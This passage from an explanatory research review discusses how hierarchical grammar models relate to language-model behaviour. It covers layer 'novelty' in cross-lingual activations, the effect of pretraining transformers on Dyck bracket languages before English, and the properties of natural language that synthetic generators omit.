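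In the first half of the theoretical network, each layer adds a more abstract message but keeps the earlier, language-specific ones for later use. The theory therefore also makes the new prediction that removing the earlier messages should make the activations for translations more similar. To remove them in a real model, Doshi and colleagues fitted a linear map that predicts each layer's activations from those of the layer before, then subtracted the predicted activations. They call the remainder the layer's novelty.

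They tested this on Mistral-7B, OLMo-3-7B and EuroLLM-9B, using European Parliament proceedings translated between English and German, Romanian, Polish and Finnish. In the intermediate layers, novelty was generally more similar across languages than the full activations were, by two measures. Subtracting the previous layer's activations, or removing whatever a linear map could predict from the individual words, improved similarity less consistently.

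These results don't exactly match those from the synthetic networks. Novelty increased similarity in most layers of Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B, but only in the first half of the synthetic networks. It reduced similarity in their second half, because the later layers carry shared information forward and the subtraction removes it.

The effect of scarce data also matches in direction but not in size. In both the synthetic experiments and earlier measurements on a multilingual model, translations were less alike when one language was rare. Doshi and colleagues found that their measure of dissimilarity fell approximately as a power law as a language became more common, with exponents of about 0.5 for the synthetic data and 0.2 for the natural languages. Making a language four times as common would therefore halve the dissimilarity in the synthetic data but reduce it by only about a quarter in the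 natural languages. The comparison is rough because the natural-language figures use each language's presence online as a substitute for its share of the training data.

A simpler explanation would need only two levels of structure, wording and meaning, instead of a deep tree. Middle layers would then be most alike because they contain the most meaning, and subtracting what earlier layers had already encoded would remove some of the wording. The tests on pretrained models can't distinguish between this explanation and the hierarchical one, because nobody knows how many levels two natural languages share.

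### Training on brackets before English

The experiments so far look for signs of hierarchy in natural data or in models trained on it. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, instead asked whether learning an artificial language first helps a transformer learn English. They compared four languages:

| Language | Example | Structure |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Dyck | ((())) | One type of bracket, nested |
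| k-Dyck | ([{}]) | Many types, nested |
| k-Shuffle Dyck | ([{])} | Many types, which may cross |
| Copy | 123123 | A string followed by its repetition |

The researchers trained each 160-million-parameter model on one of these languages, then on about 665 million tokens of web text. All three bracket languages reduced the final loss on the web text, and k-Shuffle Dyck reduced it the most. That language worked best with 500 training steps (about 33 million tokens), and longer training on brackets eventually did harm. Training first on copying didn't reduce the loss, and training first on random strings increased it, so extra training alone doesn't explain the benefit.

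A model with a billion parameters that trained first on k-Shuffle Dyck and then on text reached the same loss as one trained only on about 1.6 billion tokens of text, using 33% fewer tokens in total, counting the brackets. It was also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues found that attention heads acquired during training on the formal language remained important for syntax after the model had learned English.

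Hu and colleagues propose that a useful language has dependencies like those of natural language and is easy for transformers to learn in a way that extends to longer strings. By their theoretical criterion, k-Shuffle Dyck and 1-Dyck meet the second condition, while k-Dyck and copying don't. Copying also lacks hierarchical structure, so its failure alone can't show which condition matters. Their further experiments suggest that the hierarchical dependencies matter.

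The result supports the idea that modeling English and modeling bracket strings require some of the same skills. It is weaker evidence for context-free trees in particular, because no context-free grammar can generate k-Shuffle Dyck. Bracket strings also lack the RHM's synonyms, so a network can learn to match brackets without learning that different strings can have the same hidden parent.

### What the generators leave out

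Natural language differs from the basic RHM in at least four ways: its trees vary in shape, its sentences can be ambiguous, its rules differ greatly in frequency, and some of its dependencies cross between branches. Researchers have added most of these properties to synthetic data, usually one or two at a time.

The main results on sample size, staged learning and translations still hold when the tree varies and short stretches of text are ambiguous, but the arrangement of one layer per level doesn't. Parley and colleagues tested ambiguity of whole strings only with two-level trees. The diffusion theory of Sclocchi and colleagues assumes a fixed tree and unambiguous rules, so their experiments on photographs and text go beyond the cases for which they have calculated the threshold.

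Unequal rule frequencies matter more. At a single level, they did not change the overall rate of next-token learning, but in sparse grammars they removed the separate learning stages. Whether natural language should show such stages therefore depends on how unequal its rule frequencies are. On TinyStories and WikiText, more distant tokens became useful only with more training data, which is closer to what happens in grammars with many effective rules. But distance in a text is only a rough guide to distance in a tree, and any correlations that weaken with distance would produce the same behaviour.

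Dependencies that cross branches are the least explored. Hu and colleagues note that linguists have found few constructions that require them, but these include word order in Swiss German and the links between pronouns and what they refer to. Networks can learn crossing brackets, but the formulas for how much data each level requires all assume a context-free grammar. Sclocchi and colleagues name context dependence as a challenge for future theory. It may be important, since the best artificial language for learning English was the one with crossing brackets.

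Adding all four properties at once would also make the data less useful as a test. If rules depended on other branches, researchers would still know every hidden symbol, but they could no longer use belief propagation or the inside algorithm to calculate the best possible prediction or how a perfect network should respond to an intervention.
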